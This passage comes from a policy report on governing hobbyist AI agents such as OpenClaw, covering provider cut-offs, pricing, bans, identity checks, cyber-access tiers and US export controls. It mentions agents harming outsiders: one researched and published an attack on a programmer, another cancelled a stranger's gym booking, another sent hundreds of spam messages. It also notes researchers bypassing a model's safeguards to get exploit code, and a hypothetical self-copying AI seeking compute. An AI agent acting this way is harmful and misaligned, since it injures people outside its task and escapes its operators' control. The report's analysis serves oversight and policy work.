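Suppose that an ordinary subscriber to the $200 plan uses $100 worth of tokens a month at API prices, and that someone with an agent like the analyst's uses $1,125, the middle of that range. If one subscriber in ten runs such an agent, average use is $202.50, slightly more than the fee. If one in five does, the average is $305. The $100 is an assumption, and API prices include some profit, so Anthropic's break-even point will be different. But a fairly small minority of subscribers running agents can push average use above the fee, and the provider must then raise the price for all subscribers, tighten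 the limits or charge separately for agent use.

The Next Web gives a much higher figure of $1,000 to $5,000 a day for a single busy OpenClaw agent. At the $3 per million input tokens it quotes for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even $1,000 would buy 333 million tokens, enough for a 100,000-token request every 26 seconds for 24 hours. A few agents may have used that many, but most of the roughly 135,000 OpenClaw installations estimated at the time can't have. By comparison, a programmer quoted by VentureBeat put heavy use of Claude Code at over $1,000 a month.

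Cherny's explanation fits this arithmetic. He said that Anthropic's subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was putting customers of its own products and API first. Steinberger also suspected a commercial motive, since Anthropic had copied popular features of OpenClaw into its own software before shutting OpenClaw out. The timing gave his suspicion some support, as did the fact that the subscription still covered Claude Code. However, Cherny personally contributed improvements that made OpenClaw cheaper to run on the API, which he would have been unlikely to do if he were trying to kill it. The cost problem was real, but the cut-off also hurt a product whose founder now worked for a competitor.

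Neither man was talking about safety. The cut-off ended cheap access even for perfectly behaved agents, while an operator whose agent harassed strangers could keep running it by paying by the token.

### Google's suspensions

Google dealt with some of its OpenClaw users more harshly. Thread titles on its AI developer forum describe bans on paying subscribers to Antigravity, Google's coding tool, for using OpenClaw. They also describe the loss of access to Gemini models through the API. In April a thread about one such ban, with "Appeal Pending" in its title, had 25 replies and more than 4,500 views. Another thread was about alleged "mass" bans of people on the paid tier.

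Titles and view counts suggest that people who thought they had bought access learned of the rule from an error message. They don't show how many accounts Google closed, or whether the owners had done anything else to deserve it. Anthropic's April change was gentler because it affected users' bills but left their accounts open.

### What the price did and where the users went

In July, Anthropic began charging per token for its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reports that ordinary subscriptions stopped covering the model and that users had to buy credits instead. Per-token pricing discourages people from leaving an agent running for no reason, so fewer hobbyists will run one overnight on such a model.

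But price is a poor guide to harm. Suppose Rathbun had needed ten requests of 100,000 tokens each to research Shambaugh and write its article. That would cost about $4 at today's price for Claude Opus 5.5. It would cost about 10 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5, which according to OpenClaw costs 10 cents per million input tokens at that length. Sending 10,000 short spam messages, with one 5,000-token request for each, would cost a little over $200 on Opus but less than $6 on Haiku. So price may deter a spammer who wants the best model, but it will hardly affect one who is content with a cheap model.

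Operators could also switch to other models. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI employee hinted within days of the April change that the company would accept OpenClaw users, and in May OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent. In *Anthropic Broke My OpenClaw Stack. GPT 5.4 Put It Back Together*, the hobbyist Neas describes moving to an OpenAI model. OpenClaw's documentation lists subscription-style plans from OpenAI and three Chinese suppliers, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. Axios reports that some users looked into running models on their own machines, where no provider's terms of service would apply.

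A provider that tightened its rules for safety reasons would probably lose customers in the same way, and the operators it was most worried about might leave first. Strict rules can still hinder those operators. Anthropic's models were popular enough that the cut-off caused an uproar, and an operator who has to use a weaker model to do something unpleasant is at a disadvantage. Rules shared by several large providers would be harder to avoid, though competitors who agree on which customers to refuse may face antitrust problems.

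### What a provider can tell from one account

OpenClaw traffic is fairly easy to recognise because each request contains long, distinctive instructions and the requests tend to arrive at regular intervals. Neas found that Anthropic kept blocking OpenClaw when its requests looked too much like those of an outside framework, even after Steinberger tried to work around the restriction.

Recognising harm is harder. As with Rathbun's article, the provider usually can't tell whether a person will check an action first, because any approval step is on the operator's machine. An operator may also hold several accounts. Constant traffic isn't suspicious in itself, because one API account may belong to a business with thousands of users.

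Telemetry would help with some of this, so Shihipar's complaint is also relevant to safety, though he may not have intended that. A provider that also supplies the framework could record whether a person approved each action. But it would also learn more about the customer's private life, and hobbyists often choose open-source software to avoid that.

Mistakes are likely even with good detection. If 100 of 100,000 hobbyist accounts were harming people, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 harmful accounts and 999 harmless ones. If the company suspended every flagged account automatically, 92% of the suspensions would be wrong. A human reviewer could clear most of the 999 by reading their recent activity, but a company may not want to pay for that when these customers spend a few dollars a month.

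Anthropic's experience suggests that this worry is justified. In January its filters only had to identify which program was sending requests, which is much easier than recognising harm, and they still banned people by mistake. In April, according to Neas, Cherny said that some of the blocking seemed to come from an overactive abuse classifier.

### Should companies be making these rules?

Speed is the best argument for letting AI companies set the rules. Anthropic changed the terms for its OpenClaw users within a day of announcing the change, while the US government took 18 months to replace its framework for screening DNA orders. Providers also know things legislators don't, such as how many agents are running and what they are asked to do. And they can reverse a bad rule as fast as they made it, as with the June credit plan, which lasted two hours.

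Hobbyists would describe the same facts less kindly. Between January and June the company changed its position, or its account of its position, at least five times, and people had built their projects around each version. Steinberger asked it to reconsider before the April change, but it did not otherwise consult him. A public regulator would normally have to publish a draft, give reasons and answer objections, and a court could overturn its decision.

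The appeals processes also give users little protection. OpenAI invites users to appeal if they think it has made a mistake, and promises to "work to make things right". Google links to its appeal form in the notice of restriction. Neither page sets a deadline for a decision or offers review by anyone outside the company. The EU's Digital Services Act gives people suspended from online platforms such as social networks the right to be told why and to take the dispute to an independent body, but it is doubtful whether the Act covers someone who buys access to a model through an API.

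Customers can also push back through complaints and lawsuits. Their complaints probably helped to undo the April cut-off. ClawBeat's *A new class action lawsuit questions whether Anthropic broke the law* (2026) reports that in September some Max subscribers filed a class action accusing Anthropic of misleading them about what they were paying for. But this pressure comes from operators, who mostly want more access at a lower price. Shambaugh and the gym-goer whom Andrew's agent displaced had no subscription to cancel. If providers respond mainly to the people who pay them, they will tend to be too strict about costs and too lenient about harm to outsiders.

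Public rules could correct some of that while leaving the job to the companies. A law might require providers to give reasons for a suspension, have a person review it within a few days, and publish how many suspensions they later reversed. It could also require them to accept complaints from non-customers. Anthropic already gives an email address for reports of harmful output, but a victim has to know that Claude was involved before using that address.

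### Spending caps and default limits

A company that is unsure about an agent can cap its spending instead of ignoring it or banning its owner. The cap limits the damage from a runaway agent and doesn't require the company to judge anyone's intentions.

In October, Anthropic introduced something close to a default cap, perhaps unintentionally. Under *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, Max subscribers can get $100 or $200 of API use each month, depending on the plan, without registering a payment card. When the credit runs out, requests stop until the next month unless the customer has bought more or turned on automatic top-ups. An agent that runs every half hour on Opus 5.5 with its full history would use up $100 in five days. If it started a fresh session each time, the same credit would easily last the month.

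However, dollar caps become weaker as models become cheaper. The 500 messages that Chris Boyd's agent sent would cost about $11 on Opus 5.5, assuming a 5,000-token request for each, so a limit of $5 a day would have stopped the agent before it was halfway through. On Haiku they would cost about 28 cents, and the same cap would not have stopped it. A limit on requests per hour would work equally well on either model, but an agent can write a short program that sends all 500 messages after a single request. Only the framework or the messaging service can count the messages themselves.

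Lower limits for new accounts would suit hobbyists well, because most beginners would never reach them. Moltbook's restrictions on an agent's first day sharply reduced new agents' activity. A provider could raise the limits automatically after a few weeks without complaints, and someone with an unusual but harmless project could ask for an exception, which is easier than appealing against a ban.

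A provider could also make an agent's access expire unless its operator signs in to the account every two or three days. The agent's own requests wouldn't count, and the sign-in page could show the operator what the agent had been doing. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, so this rule would have required them to renew its access at least once. They might have clicked through without reading anything, and if they used several providers, they would have had to sign in to each one.

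## Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

A sign-in every few days can show a provider that somebody is still looking after an account, but not who that person is. Until recently, most AI companies hardly asked who their customers were. Intelligence Briefing's *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* notes that a valid credit card was enough to sign up for an AI assistant, and that free plans didn't require a card at all. OpenAI began asking some customers for government ID in April 2025, and Anthropic followed a year later. Banks have long made similar checks, known as know-your-customer (KYC).

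### What banks do, and what AI companies have copied

KYC has four parts: identification, risk assessment, monitoring and reporting. When someone opens an account, an American bank must collect their name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verify who they are. It assesses how risky the customer is, so a money-transfer business has to answer more questions than a student with a part-time job. It then watches the account for activity that doesn't fit what it knows about the customer. If something looks criminal, the bank must send the government a suspicious activity report, usually within 30 days, and it may not tell the customer.

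The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme for security researchers with these rules for banks. It likens offensive security work to a high-risk customer, who gets an extra review, and a blocked command to an unusual transaction. It leaves open whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to protect itself from liability for future break-ins.

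The comparison holds for security researchers but much less well for other customers:

| Part of KYC | Banks | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Every customer, at the start | Some customers, for certain models or after suspicious activity |
| Risk assessment | Every customer | Mainly applicants to special programmes |
| Monitoring | Every account | Automated checks on most accounts, with stricter conditions in special programmes |
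| Reporting | A legal duty | Mostly the company's choice |

Monitoring by an AI provider is also more intrusive than monitoring by a bank. A bank can see that a customer paid a clinic, while a provider whose model sorts the customer's email may process the clinic's letter. Adding a passport to that account links the customer's legal name to a lot of private information.

### OpenAI's organisation verification

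In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, a status that gave API customers access to its most advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), customers originally needed a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations might not qualify.

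Every API account belongs to an "organisation", even if a single hobbyist is its only member. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan pointed out that the check covers the organisation and not each person who uses its account. This gap matters much more for a company with 200 developers than for a person working alone.

Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* gives several likely reasons for OpenAI's check, including keeping out developers from hostile countries, protecting the models from copying, and connecting a real person to dangerous requests that get past the safeguards. Only the last reason has much to do with hobby agents.

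OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes separate checks for businesses and individuals. An individual must present an original, unexpired government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI accepts passports, driver's licences, national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. It refuses photocopies, student cards and digital driver's licences. It has also replaced the 90-day limit with a stricter one. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block the access of anyone who tries to verify more.

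It is hard to find out which OpenAI models require identity verification. In 2025 they included o3 and at least some access to GPT-5, according to a developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Cannot Access Business Tier or Fine-Tune GPT-4.1 / GPT-4o / o1*. OpenAI's current verification page doesn't name any models. Its *Image generation* guide says developers "may need" to verify before using the GPT Image models. For other models, a hobbyist may learn of the requirement only when asked to verify.

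Customers can still use many models without showing a passport. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company requires a phone number before it issues a customer's first API key, but not for later keys. In July 2026, a new customer called Hiva62 wrote in *API Dashboard Chat interface says I need to add credits* that they had bought $10 of credit and used models through the API without the identity check. That credit could run an agent that costs four cents a day for about eight months.

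### Do Anthropic's checks cover API keys?

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026 through Persona, a company that compares ID documents with selfies. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives broad reasons for a check, including access to certain capabilities and "routine platform integrity checks". Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes a spokesperson who gave a narrower reason, saying that Anthropic asks for verification in a small number of cases where activity suggests fraud or abuse.

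Under new privacy terms that took effect on July 8, the data Anthropic may collect includes images of ID documents, the details printed on them, photos or videos of the user, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements that software uses to recognise a face (CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*). Spokesperson Michael Aciman said the change affected a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Showing ID gives these users a way to appeal and keep their accounts, which is an improvement on the suspensions without warning that some OpenClaw users faced earlier in the year.

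The July terms don't cover API keys. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits them to consumer accounts on the Free, Pro and Max plans and excludes the Claude Developer Platform, where developers get their keys. But a privacy policy describes what a company does with data, so this exclusion doesn't stop Anthropic from asking API customers for ID under other terms. The help page on identity checks doesn't exempt API customers, and those who want fewer restrictions on security work have to verify their identity.

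An ordinary hobbyist can therefore get an Anthropic API key without showing a passport, but has no promise that the company won't ask for one later. Somewhat oddly, the July terms cover an operator who connects OpenClaw through a Pro subscription but not one who runs the same agent with an API key.

In June, a US export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the company withdrew the models for everyone because it had no immediate way to tell who its users were.

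### About 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Sign-up forms do little to stop someone willing to create thousands of accounts. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). They did this through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, according to Anthropic. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, although Anthropic doesn't sell access in China.

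According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Each account's traffic may have looked fairly normal. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, and an OpenClaw agent that wakes every half hour makes that many requests in two weeks. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The registration details were false, so Anthropic worked out who was behind the accounts from their behaviour.

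The accusation comes from a competitor that uses the same post to argue for export controls, and the post doesn't include the underlying records. The number of accounts matters more here than who controlled them, and Anthropic is best placed to know that number.

OpenAI's limit of one account per person would make such a network much harder to run, because 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people's documents. But few hobbyists want that many. After a ban, someone like MJ Rathbun's operator would need only one new account, and might get it with a new email address and another card. A provider could ask for ID when a new account shares a payment method or device with a banned one. This would catch some returning offenders without asking anything of people who have done nothing wrong.

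Anthropic's response was similarly selective. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most.

### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic run their strictest identity checks on people who want help with cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders use the same skills, so a model that refuses every suspicious request also refuses a software maintainer who wants to know whether a reported flaw is real.

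OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and announced additional tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware. It makes some models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, refuse less often, but the newest models keep their usual safeguards. Daybreak Red adds specialised cybersecurity models for approved penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

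An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that its holder is present. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that OpenAI wants both the ID and the key because the ID connects a real person to the account once, while the key makes it much harder for a thief to take over the account afterwards. OpenAI first gave existing members until September 1 to comply, then extended the deadline to October 1. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

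Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, at the same price. Anyone can buy Fable, which blocks or limits risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer such restrictions and requires an application. For most other work the difference is small, so someone whose agent sorts email would gain almost nothing from approval. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards stepped in.

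The product page describes Mythos as available to vetted organisations, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now also admits individuals. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to get into a system | Organisations |
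| Specialized Access | Tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government |

Every tier includes Mythos. An individual applies with a photo ID, a selfie if Anthropic asks for one, and a description of their security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. It retains members' data to watch for misuse and can withdraw access at any time.

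Defense Access also limits the use of API keys, which work for anyone who has them. Members may currently use keys that expire within seven days, but from December 15, 2026, the tier won't allow API keys. Members who use the API will have to switch to temporary credentials, which suit a company with its own engineers better than a hobbyist who has pasted a key into OpenClaw's settings. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that customers attach the special access to a particular workspace, so the rule doesn't affect their other workspaces.

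### Persona and the risk of a leak

Attackers can steal the passports and selfies that a company collects. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a customer service contractor and might have obtained ID photos from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Flagged Claude users are in a similar position because they must submit ID to keep their accounts.

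Anthropic leaves the images on Persona's systems instead of copying them to its own, so there are fewer copies to steal. This matters because people can't change their face the way they can change a leaked password. But Persona also works for OpenAI, Reddit and LinkedIn, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, so one successful attack on Persona could affect the customers of many companies.

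Gizmodo also reports that researchers found Persona checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, after which Discord abandoned a plan to use Persona. Other critics object that the investor Peter Thiel has backed the company. The watchlist finding is the more serious complaint because it concerns what happened to people's data, and an investor's politics reveal little about how a company handles data.

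Anthropic promises not to train models on identity data or share it for marketing. A June version of its *Identity verification on Claude* also stated that Persona had to delete the data in line with limits set by Anthropic. By August, that sentence was gone and the page referred to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural. Anthropic may still enforce the same limits, but neither version stated how many days the data could be kept, which users would want to know before uploading a passport.

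### Losing anonymity

Many people would rather not attach their names to harmless projects, such as using an agent to research an illness, look for a new job or plan how to leave an abusive partner. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects some users to respond by moving to providers that don't check identity or by running models themselves. Most of those who leave for privacy will be harmless, but the provider can no longer monitor any who aren't.

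Still, a provider can know a customer's name without making it public. If a provider had verified the identity of MJ Rathbun's operator, it could have forwarded Shambaugh's complaint or named the operator to a court. Anthropic says it will disclose identity data in response to valid legal process. A victim would have to find the right provider and perhaps pay a lawyer, so this arrangement protects operators considerably more than it helps victims.

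### People who can't pass

Some people have no document that the companies accept. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse digital driver's licences and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement card may have to delay verification too. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which helps migrants but not people who live where the company doesn't offer its API. It warns that using the API from an unsupported country can lead to suspension.

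The rules are less clear for people who have moved. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about Russian IDs, one reply described the official answer as "try it out and see". That advice is awkward because OpenAI threatens to block people who attempt several verifications.

People with valid documents can also fail verification. One solo developer reported that the process appeared to succeed on the first attempt but ended in "Identity rejected", with no option to try again (*Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*). OpenAI doesn't give details of such decisions, and its support staff can't overturn them. In a guide to Daybreak problems, OpenAI also apologises for a technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed some individual Blue members' access and made them reapply.

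A forum complaint can't show how often this happens. But a hobbyist who fails an identity check has fewer alternatives than an employee, who can usually ask their employer to deal with it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that limiting access to approved users was widening the divide between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity. Opening Defense Access to individuals has since narrowed that divide somewhat.

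Failing an identity check does fairly little harm if the person is denied only a special tier. OpenAI and Anthropic both let rejected applicants keep the access they already had. If every API key required ID, a blurry photo or the wrong passport could end a person's hobby.

### Stolen and borrowed identities

Identity checks work least well on people determined to get round them. A selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, although faked photos and videos are improving. Someone who passes the check with a stolen identity is worse than an anonymous customer, because the provider's records then name an innocent person. If the thief's agent harasses someone, the person whose identity was stolen may face the complaint or the lawsuit.

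Borrowing an account is simpler, because a friend with a clean record can pass every check honestly and then share it. Anthropic's rules limit an individual's access to that individual, and a hardware key makes secret theft difficult, but neither physically prevents someone from signing in and handing over the laptop. The lender may lose their own access and have to explain what the borrower did, which is probably enough to deter many hobbyists. A criminal who pays strangers for verified accounts risks less.

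### A name on file doesn't supervise an agent

Even if nobody steals or lends an identity and Persona never loses a photo, the provider can know who an operator is without that person watching the agent. An operator can pass the check in the afternoon, set an agent running and go to bed.

Nothing known about Andrew, whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, suggests that he would have failed an identity check, and MJ Rathbun's operator might well have passed one. Both agents had too much freedom, and verifying their operators' names would not have reduced it.

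Identity checks can make people more careful, because they know that a complaint may reach them. That might have worked on Rathbun's operator, who seems to have valued anonymity, but it would have done little for Andrew, who blogged about the incident himself. The checks therefore help establish who answers for harm, but they hardly help anyone see or stop an agent while it is running. Litan made a related point about security in 2025, arguing that dealing with misuse also requires attention to how users behave.

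Current checks include few questions about supervision, as Anthropic's programme shows. Applicants for Defense Access describe their work and protect their accounts against theft. Rules that restrict the work itself apply only at access levels that individuals can't enter. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must limit what their systems can connect to on the internet, and in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A firm that uses Claude to provide security services to customers must have its staff review the results before delivery.

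Some of these rules would suit hobbyists well. A provider could ask an operator which actions the agent must submit for approval, who can switch it off, and how quickly that person would respond to a complaint. The provider couldn't verify all the answers remotely, and operators would learn which answers are acceptable. But the questions would at least make operators think about how to switch the agent off before they need to.

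### Three hobbyists at three tiers

Most of the objections are somewhat weaker if companies check identity only for capabilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands. Forrester compares simple chatbot requests with ordinary web searches, for which nobody expects to show ID. Both companies already apply this principle to cybersecurity, as three hypothetical hobbyists illustrate.

Nadia has an OpenClaw agent that summarises newsletters and drafts replies to her friends. She gives OpenAI a phone number, pays with a card and never shows a passport. If her agent receives a hidden instruction to break into a website, the model's standard safeguards should make it refuse. A leak at Persona can't expose her documents because she never sent any.

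Tom maintains a free program for reading PDF files, and strangers keep reporting security flaws in it. He wants an agent to test which reports are real, but the standard safeguards often stop it. He can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. To do so, he must pass an ID check, describe his project, give up some privacy and, at OpenAI, have a hardware key. In return he gets help that would also be useful to someone attacking his users. That seems fair, provided he can get a human review if the ID check goes wrong.

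Ines collects old internet routers and wants an agent to write working exploits for them. She has permission to attack the routers because she owns them, but an exploit that works on hers will probably work on every router of the same model in other people's homes. Anthropic classifies this as Red Team work, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts applications from individuals for it. She could register a firm. Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof from firms, including a recent public credit, in the firm's name, for discovering a vulnerability. She would also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing connections, and might still not get approval.

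The tier is hard on Ines, who may be trustworthy. A club could help her, as community biology labs help amateurs who can't order materials to a home address. It could own the machines, isolate its network and supervise members' work. Anthropic's rules don't mention clubs, but they let non-profits apply as organisations, so a well-run club might qualify if it could provide the required proof of experience.

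Andrew and Rathbun's operator would both have been in Nadia's tier, because booking classes and writing blog posts require no special capability. Asking everyone in that tier for a passport would put the full burden of identity checks on a very large number of harmless people. A better rule would be to ask for one only after a credible complaint and pause the agent until its operator responds, though the agent could keep running if it automatically switched to another provider.

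## Customer checks ordered or proposed by governments

Each AI company decides for itself whom to check, so an operator paused or banned by one company can move to another. A government can require every company to run the same checks. The United States has considered doing this several times since 2023 and briefly did something similar in June 2026. Some of these measures would have affected hobbyists, although they were never the target.

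### A threshold for very large training runs

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers, which rent out computing power, to identify their biggest AI customers. They were concerned that Chinese organisations that couldn't legally buy advanced American chips could still rent them over the internet, and that a company might train a dangerous model without any official knowing.

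The scheme uses billing data. Cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip, so they can convert a customer's chip-hours into total calculations without looking at any code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a set threshold. The provider would then verify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, and ask roughly what the computing power is for. It would keep records, report customers who match high-risk profiles defined by the government, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the check.

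They proposed an initial threshold equal to the amount of computation used to train models like GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023. They expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold, leaving few borderline cases.

A hobbyist's agent uses far less computation than the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion calculations to read one, so an OpenClaw agent that sends 4.8 million tokens a day, as in the earlier cost example, accounts for about 10¹⁸ calculations a day. It would take roughly 55,000 years to reach the threshold. Even then, the check would usually identify the model provider instead of the hobbyist, because the provider rents the chips and the hobbyist only pays the provider.

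Egan and Heim knew that the scheme would miss small users. They excluded the computing power used to run finished models from their proposal, and argued that a threshold low enough to cover every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They mention agents once, in a footnote about an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity should stop it. But a hobbyist's agent that has its operator's payment card and passwords would rent in a real person's name, and a copy of a small agent would fall far below the threshold.

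### The cloud rule that has not taken effect

The Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, proposed on January 29, 2024, would have affected many more people. It would have required American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers, however little computing power they rented. It covered any service on which customers can run software of their own choosing, expressly including free trials and virtual private servers, the cheap rented machines on which some hobbyists keep OpenClaw running.

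Before opening an account for a foreign individual, the company would have to collect:

- the person's full legal name and street address, and the places from which they will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the person uses or manages the account, with dates and times

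The company would also have to verify the person's identity, with documents or by other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. It would have to make sure that foreign firms reselling its services did the same. A separate part of the rule would require reports on training runs for large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

American citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States are exempt. But a company must find out which customers are exempt and use "reasonable due diligence" to check those who claim to be. A hobbyist in Ohio might therefore have to answer questions even though she is exempt.

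Suppose she and a hobbyist in Lisbon run identical agents on small American servers. He would have to provide everything on the list, while she would only have to show that she is in the United States. If he moved his agent to a computer at home, he would have to provide nothing. He could still use an American model through its API, because API customers don't normally run their own software on the provider's machines and so seem to fall outside the definition. The rule would therefore identify some people through the server they rent and miss others whose agents do the same things.

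It also wasn't meant to help people like Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked. Its stated purposes include making it easier for law enforcement to request records. A private victim would still have to find the right hosting company first.

Cloud companies also objected to the proposal. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*, its "expansive" definition would also cover proxy services and the systems that look up web addresses. The proposal included audits and civil and criminal penalties. A small hosting company might decide that serving foreign hobbyists who pay a few dollars a month isn't worth the trouble.

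The rule has not taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed. The proposal was based on two executive orders, one that President Trump signed in January 2021 and one on AI that President Biden signed in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The company suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

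The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Officials feared that hostile actors would do the same.

Anthropic replied that the danger was no greater than before. It reported that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. But if it is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on June 12 could have continued that evening with a model the order didn't cover.

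On June 26 the department let selected organisations use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that they were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Individuals had to wait until the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

The eventual remedy was a new classifier rather than a restriction based on nationality. Anthropic trained it to block the Amazon researchers' technique, which it does in more than 99% of cases, and government testers examined it. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, including those from hobbyists. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is a much smaller inconvenience than losing access altogether.

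The identity checks Anthropic introduced in April would not have been enough for it to obey the order without shutting everyone out. They covered only some users, and they verified users' identity but not their citizenship. Many driver's licences don't show citizenship. A passport does, but American export rules normally count permanent residents as US persons, and a German passport wouldn't show whether its holder had a green card. To exclude foreigners reliably, Anthropic would have had to examine every American customer's documents too, building a large collection of sensitive records for an order that lasted 18 days.

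Nationality is also a very poor predictor of what someone will do with an agent. The order cut off a Canadian who used Fable to sort newsletters, but as written it would have left an American criminal with full access. The practical effect on many hobbyists was probably small, since OpenClaw can switch to another model when the first is unavailable.

The episode shows that a government can stop an American company's model quickly. Commerce acted within three days of the release, faster than any licensing process is likely to. That speed would be valuable if a model were helping thousands of agents break into hospitals. But the order couldn't separate the harmful users from the rest, and the company, which was better placed to do so, lacked the information it needed.

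### Was the order legal?

The department sent the order as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

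Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

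The law firm Mayer Brown sees problems with both. Export law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The military intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, so it is a strange basis for excluding Canadians. The firm accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

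The most important dispute for hobbyists is whether using a model through an API counts as an export. The user receives text, while the model stays on the provider's servers. The department said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill now in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors don't think it already has that power. If the department's new reading is correct, it could require a licence before any foreign hobbyist sends a prompt to an American model.

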